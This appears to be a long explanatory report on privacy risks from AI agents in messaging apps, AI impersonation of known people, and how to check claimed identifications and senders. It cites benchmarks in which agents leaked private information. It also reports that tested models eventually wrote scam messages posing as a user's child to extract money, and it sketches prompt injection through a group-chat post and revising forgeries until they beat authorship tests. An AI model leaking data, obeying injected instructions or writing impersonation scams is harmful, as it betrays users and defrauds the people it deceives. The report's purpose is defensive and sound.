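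*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes another way to trace an agent, for use when the agent has caused harm. An investigator gives the agent distinctive text to read, and the company that supplies its language model uses that text to find the account behind it. This method doesn't depend on the agent resembling its owner.

Li reports that security researchers found Moltbook's whole database unprotected. *Form Without Function* (2026) points out that the platform held owners' personal data together with their agents' login credentials. Someone with access to such records could identify an agent's owner directly, without comparing writing styles.

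### People who write to someone with an assistant

Jonas may have an assistant too. If it can read his chats, it has access to years of Hanne's messages and can save notes about her shifts, her worries and how she writes. She never agreed to this, may not know about it, and has no way to see or correct the notes. The notes on her style could also help someone imitate her.

Register and colleagues call it weak access when a system acquires someone's information, and strong access when a person perceives or understands it. Jonas's assistant has at least weak access to everything Hanne tells him. This access can harm her even if nobody reads the notes, for example if an automated system uses them to make a decision about her. It also reduces her control over who learns what, and other theories treat that control as central to privacy.

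Borges and Gill report that Liv took part in seven WhatsApp groups and two Signal groups, with about 15 to 20 people in total. Borges asked some of them individually for permission but added Liv to other groups without asking. One friend, who had agreed to Liv's presence, posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react. Nobody had told her that the photo could end up in a memory store that Borges controlled.

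Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process and store what people say. Many people are used to chatbots that remember things about their user, but an agent in a group can remember things about everyone, while only its owner controls the memory. This evidence comes from one agent, its builder, and interviews with 12 of the people who encountered it, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

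Group members also couldn't tell whether Borges had asked for a particular message, had given Liv a general instruction, or knew nothing about it. Some tried to get gossip about him out of Liv. One person pretended to be Borges to make Liv act on his behalf, but Liv detected this by checking the message's metadata. An assistant that skipped this check could give Hanne's secrets to anyone who convincingly claimed to be Jonas.

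### Assistants in the main messaging apps

WhatsApp users can already talk to Meta's own assistant. In September, WhatsApp also began testing chats with other companies' agents, starting with very few users on Android, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026). WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026) reports an iPhone version later that month and a limit of five agents per account. The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) links the timing to the EU, which had just forced Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants.

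*WhatsApp will soon let users chat with third-party AI agents* (Mendes, 2026) explains that people can give these agents tasks to carry out. Chatting with an agent doesn't in itself mean that it can read the user's other chats. But Hanne could still paste Jonas's messages into the chat, or connect the same agent to her calendar and email elsewhere.

| Assistant | Apps | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
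| Meta's assistant | WhatsApp | Answer people who address it and summarise unread messages |
| Agents from other companies | WhatsApp, in testing | Chat with the user and carry out tasks |
| Meta's business agent | WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger | Reply to customers for a business |
| Agents that people run themselves | WhatsApp, Signal and others | Read and send messages in the chats their owner connects |

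A message to a local shop may get a reply from Meta's business agent (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*). Agents that people run themselves can have the widest access, because their owners decide what to connect. Borges bought Liv its own phone number so that it could join groups as a separate contact. CyberInsider reports that some of the exposed Clawdbot agents were connected directly to encrypted messaging apps.

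### Signal's objections

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). She is mainly concerned about agents with access to the whole device. Apps like Signal rely on the phone's operating system to keep other software away from their messages, but an agent built into that system can get around this separation. At Davos in January 2026, she called this "breaking the blood-brain barrier between the application and the operating system", according to Slashdot.

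She also warns that attackers could take control of such an agent. According to The Next Web, she thinks they would most likely use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a post in the swimming group could contain an instruction to forward the user's recent chats. A person would ignore it, but an agent might obey, and it would already have access to the decrypted messages.

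Developers stress how useful such access can be, as with the Christmas shopping that the head of Microsoft AI predicted. For privacy, Meta points to Private Processing, which addresses the fear that Meta will read the messages. But it doesn't stop an agent with permission to send messages from following an attacker's instructions.

Even if someone can hijack an agent, encryption still protects messages from the service and from anyone watching the network, and an attacker would have to get at the agents one by one. Whittaker therefore goes too far when she suggests that encryption "no longer matters" in that case. But a group chat is only as private as its least protected device. If each of ten members independently has a one-in-ten chance of running an agent that can be hijacked, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

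### Whether agents respect the setting

*Loose Lips* (2026) uses medical details to illustrate contextual integrity, the theory of privacy introduced with Hanne's case. A patient may reasonably share such details with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to receive them. Breaking a setting's rules isn't always wrong. Register and colleagues describe a method for first identifying the breach and then judging whether it serves the purpose of the setting and the interests of those involved. For example, telling a paramedic about Hanne's medication might be justified even if she had mentioned it only to Jonas.

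An assistant that followed this theory would have kept the interview out of the reply to Hanne's manager. Several recent tests suggest that agents often fail to do this. CIMemories, a 2025 test, gave models stored facts about a user and tasks for which only some of those facts were appropriate. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites the test's finding that leading models used up to 69% of the facts inappropriately.

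*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that use email, calendars and to-do lists. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of the scenarios. Some included private items that appeared next to what they needed. Others shared far too much when the request was vague, or sent information to someone who shouldn't have received it, as in the reply to Hanne's manager.

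Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *AgentCIScope*, giving agents 936 tasks involving 11 apps and services, including WhatsApp, Gmail and Slack. They made sure that each task could be completed without the protected information, and counted a leak if the agent sent any of it to someone who shouldn't have it. The table gives some of their results. The second column names the software that connects the model to the apps.

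| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are higher than people should expect in everyday use. Guo and colleagues designed the requests to make agents include too much, for example by asking for a summary that needed no further explanation, and then kept only the tasks that had made another agent leak. The comparisons between agents are more informative. All of them completed at least 93% of the tasks, so unfinished work doesn't explain why some leaked less. Claude Opus 5 also leaked less with one program than with another, so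 choosing a careful model isn't enough.

The agents protected obviously sensitive information best. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details. Of the destinations, WhatsApp had the highest average leakage rate. Leaked preferences and bookings are a particular problem for people with pseudonyms, because a stranger may be able to work out who they are from their tastes and travel plans.

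*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models as agents that deal with several people or with different parts of one person's life. Without any privacy instructions, the models revealed or hinted at 16–30% of private facts in group chats. The rate was 40–67% when one agent had to pass information to another that served the same user, for instance when a health agent helped one that was planning a dinner. Dividing Hanne's life among several specialised assistants therefore wouldn't necessarily keep its parts separate.

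Instructions to protect privacy did not reliably solve the problem. When Wang and Jiang taught agents to replace sensitive facts with vaguer descriptions, some began to mention matters they would otherwise have left out. Hanne's assistant might learn to write "a personal appointment" instead of "an interview", and then tell her manager about an appointment when it only needed to say that she couldn't work that morning.

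## Imitating a known person in a conversation

Suppose a stranger gets hold of the chat that Jonas exported and wants to borrow money from him in Hanne's name. An AI agent could write the messages, but it would need to imitate her half-sentences, abbreviations and jokes about night shifts. It would also need to know what she and Jonas both know, such as her greyhound's name and that he lost his job in March. A message that sounds exactly like Hanne will still fail if it asks how his work is going.

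The agent also has to fool a particular reader or test. Jonas knows Hanne well but reads her messages quickly, often while doing something else. A forensic authorship test measures writing habits that Jonas has never noticed, but it doesn't use any knowledge of Hanne's life. Researchers have mostly studied friends and authorship tests separately. In these studies, AI imitations fooled friends fairly often but usually failed the authorship tests.

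### Three-minute chats with people who knew the person

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built AI imitations of 12 people and tested them on 114 of those people's acquaintances. In each three-minute chat, the acquaintance wrote to either the real person or an imitation, then guessed which it was. Some chats started with a topic that needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a question only that person could answer, such as one about their favourite holiday. The researchers delayed the imitations' replies to match the real person's typing speed.

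The imitations used either prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and adds instructions and samples of the person's writing to each request, in this case a chat of 15 to 38 messages. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, in this case the person's real replies in past conversations. The prompted models were large commercial ones from 2024, and the fine-tuned model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one that anyone can download. "Memory" in the table means that the model could also look up facts from the person's old messages.

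| Who was writing | Share of chats in which the acquaintance believed it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, layered memory | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted, layered memory | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, layered memory | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, layered memory | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, layered memory | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set, no memory | 42.1% |
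| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set, simple memory | 40.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full set, layered memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The best imitation passed in 44.44% of its chats, but the real people passed in only 70.53% of theirs. Participants knew that they might be talking to an AI, so they sometimes doubted their own friends. Their verdicts were therefore weak evidence. If half of all chats were with the best imitation, an acquaintance who decided they had talked to the real person would be right only 61% of the time.

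After fine-tuning on 500 examples, the small model performed about as well as the best prompted one. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is far too small to support Shi and colleagues' claim that 500 examples are enough to exceed prompted models. The result is still worrying, because Hanne writes 500 messages in a couple of months. The computing cost less than $5, not counting the work of collecting and cleaning the messages.

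The researchers also tried the kind of scam that Jonas might face. All the models they tested eventually played along and invented an emergency to get money. In one example, Claude wrote to a mother as her child, describing a car crash, a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills. It apologised about the car, which the parents had helped to buy the year before, a detail that could make a parent stop doubting.

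### How the layered memory works

A model fine-tuned on Hanne's messages may write like her without being able to produce the right fact when Jonas mentions it. The usual remedy is a program that searches old messages for passages similar to the current conversation. Shi and colleagues found that such searches often returned disconnected or outdated fragments, so they organised the memories in three layers. With invented examples for Hanne, these would look like this:

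| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Summaries of single conversations | The greyhound was limping on Sunday and sees the vet on Tuesday |
| Middle | Related events combined | The greyhound injured a leg in spring and recovered by June |
| Top | Lasting patterns | Hanne has had a retired racing greyhound for years and worries about its health |

A language model writes all three layers in advance. During the chat, a second model has the whole top layer in its context. If Jonas asks "how's the leg?", it picks the entry about the greyhound and opens the more detailed memories linked to that entry. It can also search within a layer. It then passes up to seven memories to the model playing Hanne, which writes the reply.

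With the layered memory, the pass rate rose from 42.1% to 44.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Acquaintances also rated how human their partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and here the memory's effect may have depended on the topic. The average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones, where the model sometimes forced in an irrelevant remembered detail. These differences are uncertain too.

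A smaller test found a similar division between style and knowledge. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer answered 60 questions, several versions of a small language model answered them as that person, and seven friends ranked the answers by how likely they were to be genuine. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while access to old messages helped more with opinions.

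One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. The version that was only fine-tuned answered in a friendly, casual tone that both had their appeal. The volunteer's real answer was big cities, and a version that combined fine-tuning with memory also firmly chose them. Combined versions did best overall, but the friends still ranked the real answers first more often than any imitation's.

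The researchers also varied how much of the archive the best version could use. Its answers shared more wording with the real ones as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then became slightly worse. The person may have changed since writing the oldest messages. Someone imitating Hanne would probably find the last few years of her chat with Jonas more useful than all the earlier messages.

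### What gave the imitations away

The prompted models in *IMPersona* were too polished and far too enthusiastic, even when they used the person's abbreviations and emoji. The fine-tuned model sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject or its opinion halfway through. The researchers think it learned this from the training messages. Real chats are full of sudden turns caused by things outside the conversation, which don't appear in the text the model was trained on.

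Acquaintances consistently caught imitations by asking about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl half-time show or where the other person was at that moment. The tested models couldn't look anything up. An agent with web access could find out about the show, but it would still have to guess where the person was. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help, because the models stayed in character.

Being close to someone did little to help people spot an imitation of them. Even friends and siblings did badly if they rarely exchanged messages with the person. Only frequent texting and experience with AI clearly predicted who would spot an imitation, so Jonas would probably be more likely to notice an imitation of Hanne than a parent who talks to her mainly by phone.

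### Tests in which nobody expected an AI

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used a three-player game that came closer to a scam, where the scammer doesn't say that some of the messages may come from an AI. One player, the judge, chats for up to ten minutes with two others whose names are hidden. One of the two is a person the judge knows, and the other is pretending to be that person.

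The first 30 rounds involved only people, all in groups who knew each other well. The judges picked the right person in 17 rounds (57%), which is statistically no better than guessing. Judges who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. So people are poor at recognising their friends from text, even when the impostor is another friend with no software to help. The game made this harder by setting a topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, and forbidding unrelated personal questions.

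The researchers then built an AI imitation of the paper's lead author without telling the judges. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, without fine-tuning. For each reply, the system searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations over about ten years. It also had a personality test and an autobiography that he had written for it, both of which a stranger would lack.

When the imitation played against one of the author's friends, who was also pretending to be him, judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Chance could easily produce either result, so the experiment can't show that the AI imitated the author better than his friends did, or that it was less convincing than the author himself. Perhaps more tellingly, when asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI.

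The imitation's most noticeable fault was overdoing his style. One judge complained about too many emoji, and another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format. A third knew that he usually says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the AI used it near the start. The imitation also failed to react as he would have. It let an insult pass when, according to one judge, he would have pushed back. In one chat, the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party, and the imitation didn't take up the subject.

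The choice of messages also affected the tone. An early version that used only his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious.

People who don't know the target are easier to fool. In the *Individual Turing Test*, five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer ranked one of the imitations above the real answers. The test used only five strangers and seven friends, all judging the same person, but the result makes sense because strangers can judge only whether an answer sounds plausible. Someone posing as Hanne to a new landlord would need little more than a few correct facts and a natural tone.

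### Deceiving an authorship test

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested whether an imitation could fool forensic software. The researchers used emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and chats, and tweets. They gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text to look like the first person's. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best.

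They checked the results with six verification methods, including LUAR, and converted the scores to likelihood ratios. Most of the ratios favored the conclusion that the imitated person had not written the text. The elaborate procedures worked no better than the single sentence. The methods rejected imitated tweets most firmly and imitated emails least firmly. AdHominem, one of the six, often gave scores too close to neutral to support either conclusion.

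Some methods were better at rejecting the imitations than at telling real people apart. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for GPT-4o's texts than for texts by other people. Zeng and Nini traced part of this to GPT-4o using a wider range of words than the people it was imitating and repeating itself less. Hanne, for example, may write "no worries" five times a day. If a model imitating her reassures people in different words each time, software that looks for recurring phrases will detect that hers is missing.

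Before comparing the chats and tweets, the researchers removed emoji and shortened stretched words such as "sooo", so the test ignored some of what Jonas would notice first. They also didn't ask people to judge the texts, so some that failed the test might still have fooled a friend.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a similar test with six newer models. They chose 100 people who had written reviews on Amazon, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They then measured how far the imitation's LUAR embedding was from those of the real reviews:

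distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two embeddings

The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. To choose a threshold for a successful imitation, the researchers measured thousands of pairs of real reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so an imitation counted as successful if its distance from the real reviews was below that. The groups overlap, so the test sometimes rejects a person's own writing and accepts a stranger's.

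The table gives each model's success rate and how many sentences it copied exactly from the samples. The researchers used a simple request and a detailed one that forbade copying.

| Model | Success rate | Copied sentences, simple request | Copied sentences, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
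| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead seems to come largely from copying. People repeat themselves too, but the researchers found only 58 identical sentences when they compared one half of each person's reviews with the other. In one case, Gemini copied a complaint about how hard it was to convince Fitbit to add a feature, changing only "fitbit" to "the developers". Copying improves Gemini's score on the distance measure because a copied sentence resembles the original.

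Copying might work better in a chat than in reviews. Nobody would be surprised if Hanne wrote "on my way, 10 mins" for the hundredth time. A longer, more unusual sentence would be riskier, because Jonas might remember it or find it by searching the conversation.

Even these low success rates may overstate how often models can imitate ordinary people. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers among 2,144, and consistent writers were easier to imitate. This was clear for every model except DeepSeek. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference, so it may not protect Hanne if she writes that way consistently.

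### Why the results differ

The friends in *IMPersona* accepted the best imitation almost half the time, while five of the six newer models almost never passed Gupta and Ishihara's test. The imitations that friends accepted most often came from fine-tuning, but both studies of authorship tests used only prompting, so they don't show whether forensic software would catch a model fine-tuned on thousands of Hanne's messages. It might catch a fine-tuned model less often than a prompted one, because fine-tuning changes the model's writing habits, whereas a prompted model has to override them.

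Those habits remained detectable even when the six models imitated 100 different people. A program that Gupta and Ishihara trained to tell human reviews and the models apart chose the right source about 87% of the time. The habits may come largely from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes earlier research in which versions of Llama without this training wrote more like people than the versions with it.

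**The kind of text** also affects how well a model imitates someone. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another of their texts, and had to write that text in their style. A verification program then compared the result with the original. The table gives GPT-4o's results.

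| Kind of text | Judged to be by the same person, with five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| Reddit posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blogs | 19% | 8% |

The model did far worse with informal writing, which is closer to chat. Giving it up to ten samples instead of two made hardly any difference. But the right-hand column shows that the high scores for news and emails have little to do with imitation. GPT-4o still passed for the author of 85% of the emails without seeing any of the person's writing, because it had information about the emails' content.

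This explains why most of Zeng and Nini's imitations failed, even though they used the same model and also worked with Enron emails. Their model rewrote a stranger's email, so the subject matter didn't help it, and three of their six methods also ignored words that reveal the topic. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the same email. An attacker who knows what Hanne would write about therefore starts with an advantage, but a test that ignores subject matter removes much of it.

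**The attacker's effort** could affect how well an imitation works. Gupta and Ishihara report that Alperin, Leekha and colleagues fooled authorship verification systems in up to 78% of impersonation attempts in *Masks and Mimicry* (2025). Alperin's team used openly available models and more strategic attacks than a simple request for an imitation. The 78% is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with an average such as Gemini's 32.5%. Still, it shows that someone who sets out to beat a particular test may succeed even where simple prompting does poorly. An AI agent could do this by writing a message, scoring it on the test, and revising it until it passed.

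Some judges also fail on text that others classify correctly. Abbas asked GPT-4o to choose between the real continuation of a text and one written by an AI. For fiction, it chose correctly 96% of the time when GPT-4o had written the alternative. For transcripts of speech, it was right only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while a program that compared writing style was always right. The test did not involve imitations of a known person, but chat is more like speech than fiction, so a chatbot may be a poor judge of whether Hanne wrote a message.

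**The age of the models** is harder to allow for. *IMPersona*, Zeng and Nini's study and *Who are you?* all used models from 2024, and Gupta and Ishihara finished their tests in January 2026. Since then, models have become much better at recognising writers. A model that recognises Hanne's habits might also reproduce them better.

However, imitation hasn't improved steadily. GPT-5.2 is more than a year newer than GPT-4o and far more capable, yet none of its reviews passed the threshold. In *IMPersona*, a small fine-tuned model beat much larger ones. So far, the effort an attacker puts into one person's messages has mattered more than how advanced the model is. That may change if developers build assistants that write in their user's voice, which many users would like.

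### Stolen accounts, cloned voices and real cases

An impostor doesn't always need to write like Hanne. The table separates three methods that news reports often mix together.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What looks genuine to Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating her writing from a new account | Samples of her messages | The wording and perhaps the shared facts |
| Taking over her account | Her phone, her login or control of her assistant | The name, the number and the earlier conversation |
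| Cloning her voice | Recordings of her speaking | The sound of a call or voice message |

People impersonated others by text long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini recount several British murder cases in which the killer wrote to people from the victim's phone or email account. After the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, the killers sent text messages from the victims' phones to mislead investigators. These cases combined account takeover with manual imitation of the victim. The recipients had little reason to doubt the sender because the messages came from the victim's number.

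Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then wrote to her family and friends as her for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists later saw that he put them in different places in a sentence than she did. People who knew her had accepted the emails as hers, while an analysis of the grammar exposed them. Tests of AI imitations show the same contrast between human readers and linguistic analysis.

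A well-known case involving AI combined text with a cloned voice. In June 2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up a Signal account under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

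The impostor hadn't taken over Rubio's real account, and the reports don't show how much the imitated writing contributed. A politician's speeches and interviews supply plenty of material for cloning a voice. For someone like Hanne, who rarely speaks in public, a leaked chat may be easier to obtain than a recording, although the voice messages in that chat would also provide material for cloning a voice.

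AI assistants could let an intruder combine account takeover with style imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The plugin is meant to act for its user, but an intruder who gained control of an assistant with this access could write from the user's own account, using years of past messages to imitate their style and refer to shared history. If this happened to Hanne, Jonas would see a message from her number, below her real message from that morning, and could judge it only by what it asked him to do.

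## Checking a claimed identification or a claimed sender

Suppose a member of the swimming group tells the others that an AI agent has identified tidewrack as Hanne, and that such agents are right 96% of the time. Suppose also that Jonas gets a message from an unfamiliar number. The sender claims to be Hanne, with a new phone, and asks to borrow some money until Friday. The swimmers need to know how much the agent's match proves, and Jonas needs to know whether Hanne wrote to him.

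### Precision when few people have a match

The 96% may come from a test in which every target had a true match among the candidates. Outside such tests, many pseudonymous writers have no public profile to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that allows for this:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match. Among those people, T is the share whom the attacker matches correctly (the recall) and F is the share matched to the wrong person. N is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names someone anyway. The fraction divides the number of correct names by the number of all names the attacker gives. Because T and F depend only on people with a match and N only on people without one, researchers can measure the three rates once and then calculate the precision for any value of π.

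Suppose an agent has T = 0.5, F = 0.02 and N = 0.01. The table shows what happens when someone runs it on 100,000 targets.

| Share of targets with a match (π) | Correct names | Wrong names for people with a match | Wrong names for people without a match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 200 | 900 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 20 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 2 | 999 | 5% |

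The agent is equally good in every row. In the last row, it wrongly names only 1% of the people who have no match, but there are so many of them that the wrong names far outnumber the 50 correct ones.

The swimmers should therefore ask how likely it was that the agent's candidates included tidewrack. If they already know that she is one of the hospital's 11 pharmacists, π is close to 1. But if someone ran the agent on all 5,000 members of the group, looking for matches on the hospital's staff page, and only five members work there, π is 0.001. The agent would then produce two or three correct names and about 50 wrong ones.

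Suppose the attacker sets a stricter threshold, which cuts T to 0.3, F to 0.002 and N to 0.0001. With π at 0.001, 100,000 searches now give 30 correct names and about 10 wrong ones, so precision rises from 5% to 75%. But the agent misses 70% of the people it could have found, up from 50%. Lermen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a test that split Reddit users' histories in two. Their strongest method found 67.3% of users at 90% precision but only 38.4% at 99%.

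They also estimated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. They based this estimate on two simpler versions of the attack, because the strongest version ranks targets against each other and they would have had to rerun it many times.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. One in 10,000 targets has a match, so a recall of 9% gives an average of 0.09 correct names per 10,000 targets. For a precision of 90%, the attack can give only about 0.01 wrong names, so N can be at most about one in a million. The test included 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Even if the attack named none of them, the true N could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. The attack would then give six wrong names for every 0.09 correct ones, a precision of about 1.5%.

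### People named by mistake

People misidentify others even without AI. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, October 2026) describes an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania who has the same first and last name as one of seven men whom a lawsuit accuses of a gang rape at Cornell University in 2024. The student never attended Cornell. Strangers found his mobile number and sent him abusive texts, threatened his friends and family, and showed his face in angry videos. He resorted to stating on his LinkedIn profile that he does not go to Cornell. *Online 'witch hunt' sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Indonesian man also had to deny any involvement.

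If 40 people share a name and nothing else is known about them, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the right one. A shared name still feels like strong evidence because most people don't have that name. The student's accusers also ignored that he studied at a different university, which should have cleared him. Anyone checking a match should look for facts like this that would rule it out. If tidewrack posted a photo from the beach while Hanne was on the ward, that is stronger evidence against a match than five more shared hobbies would be for it.

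Police who trust a face recognition match too readily can arrest the wrong person. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the case of an innocent man the article calls Nick, one of several wrongful arrests that involved faulty use of face recognition and careless investigation. It cost him $45,000, and a court order kept him apart from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed remained. Hanne could face a similar problem if her name stayed attached to tidewrack's posts in search results or in other people's AI assistants.

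### Forged messages as false evidence

A match can also be wrong because someone faked the evidence. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a forger could publish false stories in another person's style so that the public blames that person for them. Someone who disliked Hanne could post insults about patients from a new account, using her abbreviations and mentioning a greyhound, and wait for a colleague to conclude that she wrote them.

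This possibility weakens even honest evidence. Suppose a comparison of writing style gives a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of Hanne. That figure assumes that anyone else would have written in their own style. A perfect imitation of Hanne would be just as probable as the real thing. Suppose that, if Hanne didn't write the text, there is a 5% chance that the writer was imitating her perfectly. The ratio becomes:

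1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/200) ≈ 18

If Hanne and 10 other pharmacists were equally likely beforehand to have written the text, the probability that she wrote it falls from 95% to about 65%. If the chance of an imitation is 50%, the likelihood ratio is only about 2. More text in the same style doesn't help much, because a good forger would produce that too.

Most AI imitations are far from perfect, and some of their faults would help to clear Hanne. People reuse their own phrases fairly consistently. Gupta and Ishihara measured how many three-word sequences a person's sentences shared with that person's other reviews. The writers' highest scores averaged 0.33, where 1 means an identical sentence. The same average was above 0.9 for Gemini 3 Pro's imitations and between 0.09 and 0.29 for the other five models'. A forgery may therefore repeat Hanne's phrases too exactly or too rarely, though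 a colleague who sees a screenshot won't measure this.

Screenshots and exported chats are weak evidence on their own because anyone can edit them. End-to-end encryption doesn't solve this. In Signal's protocol, Jonas's phone checks each message with a secret key that it shares with Hanne's phone, so either phone could have produced the message. Jonas knows that he didn't write it, so he can tell that it came from Hanne's phone, but he can't prove that to anyone else. If he leaks their conversation, Hanne can plausibly deny having written her messages, but she also can't use the encryption to prove that a leaked conversation is fake.

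### What courts ask for

In US federal courts, the side that presents a message must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the claimed person wrote it. That evidence can include the message's content and style, together with the circumstances. Forgers copy these features, so records from the phone or the service may matter more in a disputed case.

Expert testimony has to pass a stricter test. The side that calls the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An AI agent's statement that it is "95% confident" isn't a measured error rate. To measure one, someone would have to test the agent on messages similar in length and kind to those in dispute, preferably including forgeries.

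Zeng and Nini regard the likelihood ratio as the basis for interpreting forensic evidence, but courts have sometimes objected to its use. In *R v T*, a 2010 case about shoe marks, the English Court of Appeal objected to an expert calculating likelihood ratios from data it considered inadequate. The same objection could apply to a ratio based on Hanne's habits, since nobody has good figures for how many pharmacists write "tmrw".

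These rules don't apply to the swimming group, and an employer can often act on less evidence than a criminal court would need. So the people most likely to accuse Hanne may also do the least to check the evidence.

### Four ways to check a message

Jonas can't rely on whether the message sounds like Hanne, since people often accept imitations of their friends and sometimes reject the friends themselves. He can instead contact her another way, ask for a phrase they have agreed on, ask about something they did recently, or compare encryption keys. How well each works depends on who is writing:

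| Check | Impostor with a new account | Intruder who moved her account to another phone | Intruder using her phone | Her assistant, without her knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel | Works | Works unless the intruder also gets her calls | May fail if that channel is on the same phone | Works if she answers herself |
| Agreed phrase | Works | Works | Works unless the phrase is on the phone | Works unless the assistant has seen it |
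| Recent shared event | Usually works | Usually works | May fail if her messages mention it | May fail if her messages mention it |
| Key comparison | Shows only that the key is new | Works | Fails | Fails |

Checking through a second channel is the best first step, because the attacker would have to control that channel too. Jonas should call Hanne on the number he has had for years, not the new one, or ask someone who is with her. He should make the call himself, because an attacker who clones Hanne's voice can ring him from any number, but can answer a call to her old number only by controlling that number or her phone. He should be more suspicious if the message gives a reason why she can't talk, such as a broken microphone.

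An agreed phrase helps when Jonas can't reach Hanne any other way, or when he isn't sure about a voice on the phone. They should choose it in person and never write it in a chat, where it could end up in an export, a backup or an assistant's notes. It shouldn't be the greyhound's name or anything else an outsider could find. Even a good phrase can fail if an impostor writes to both of them at once, gets the phrase from Hanne while posing as Jonas, and then repeats it to Jonas while posing as Hanne. They should therefore say it only on a call one of them makes to a known number, and replace it afterwards.

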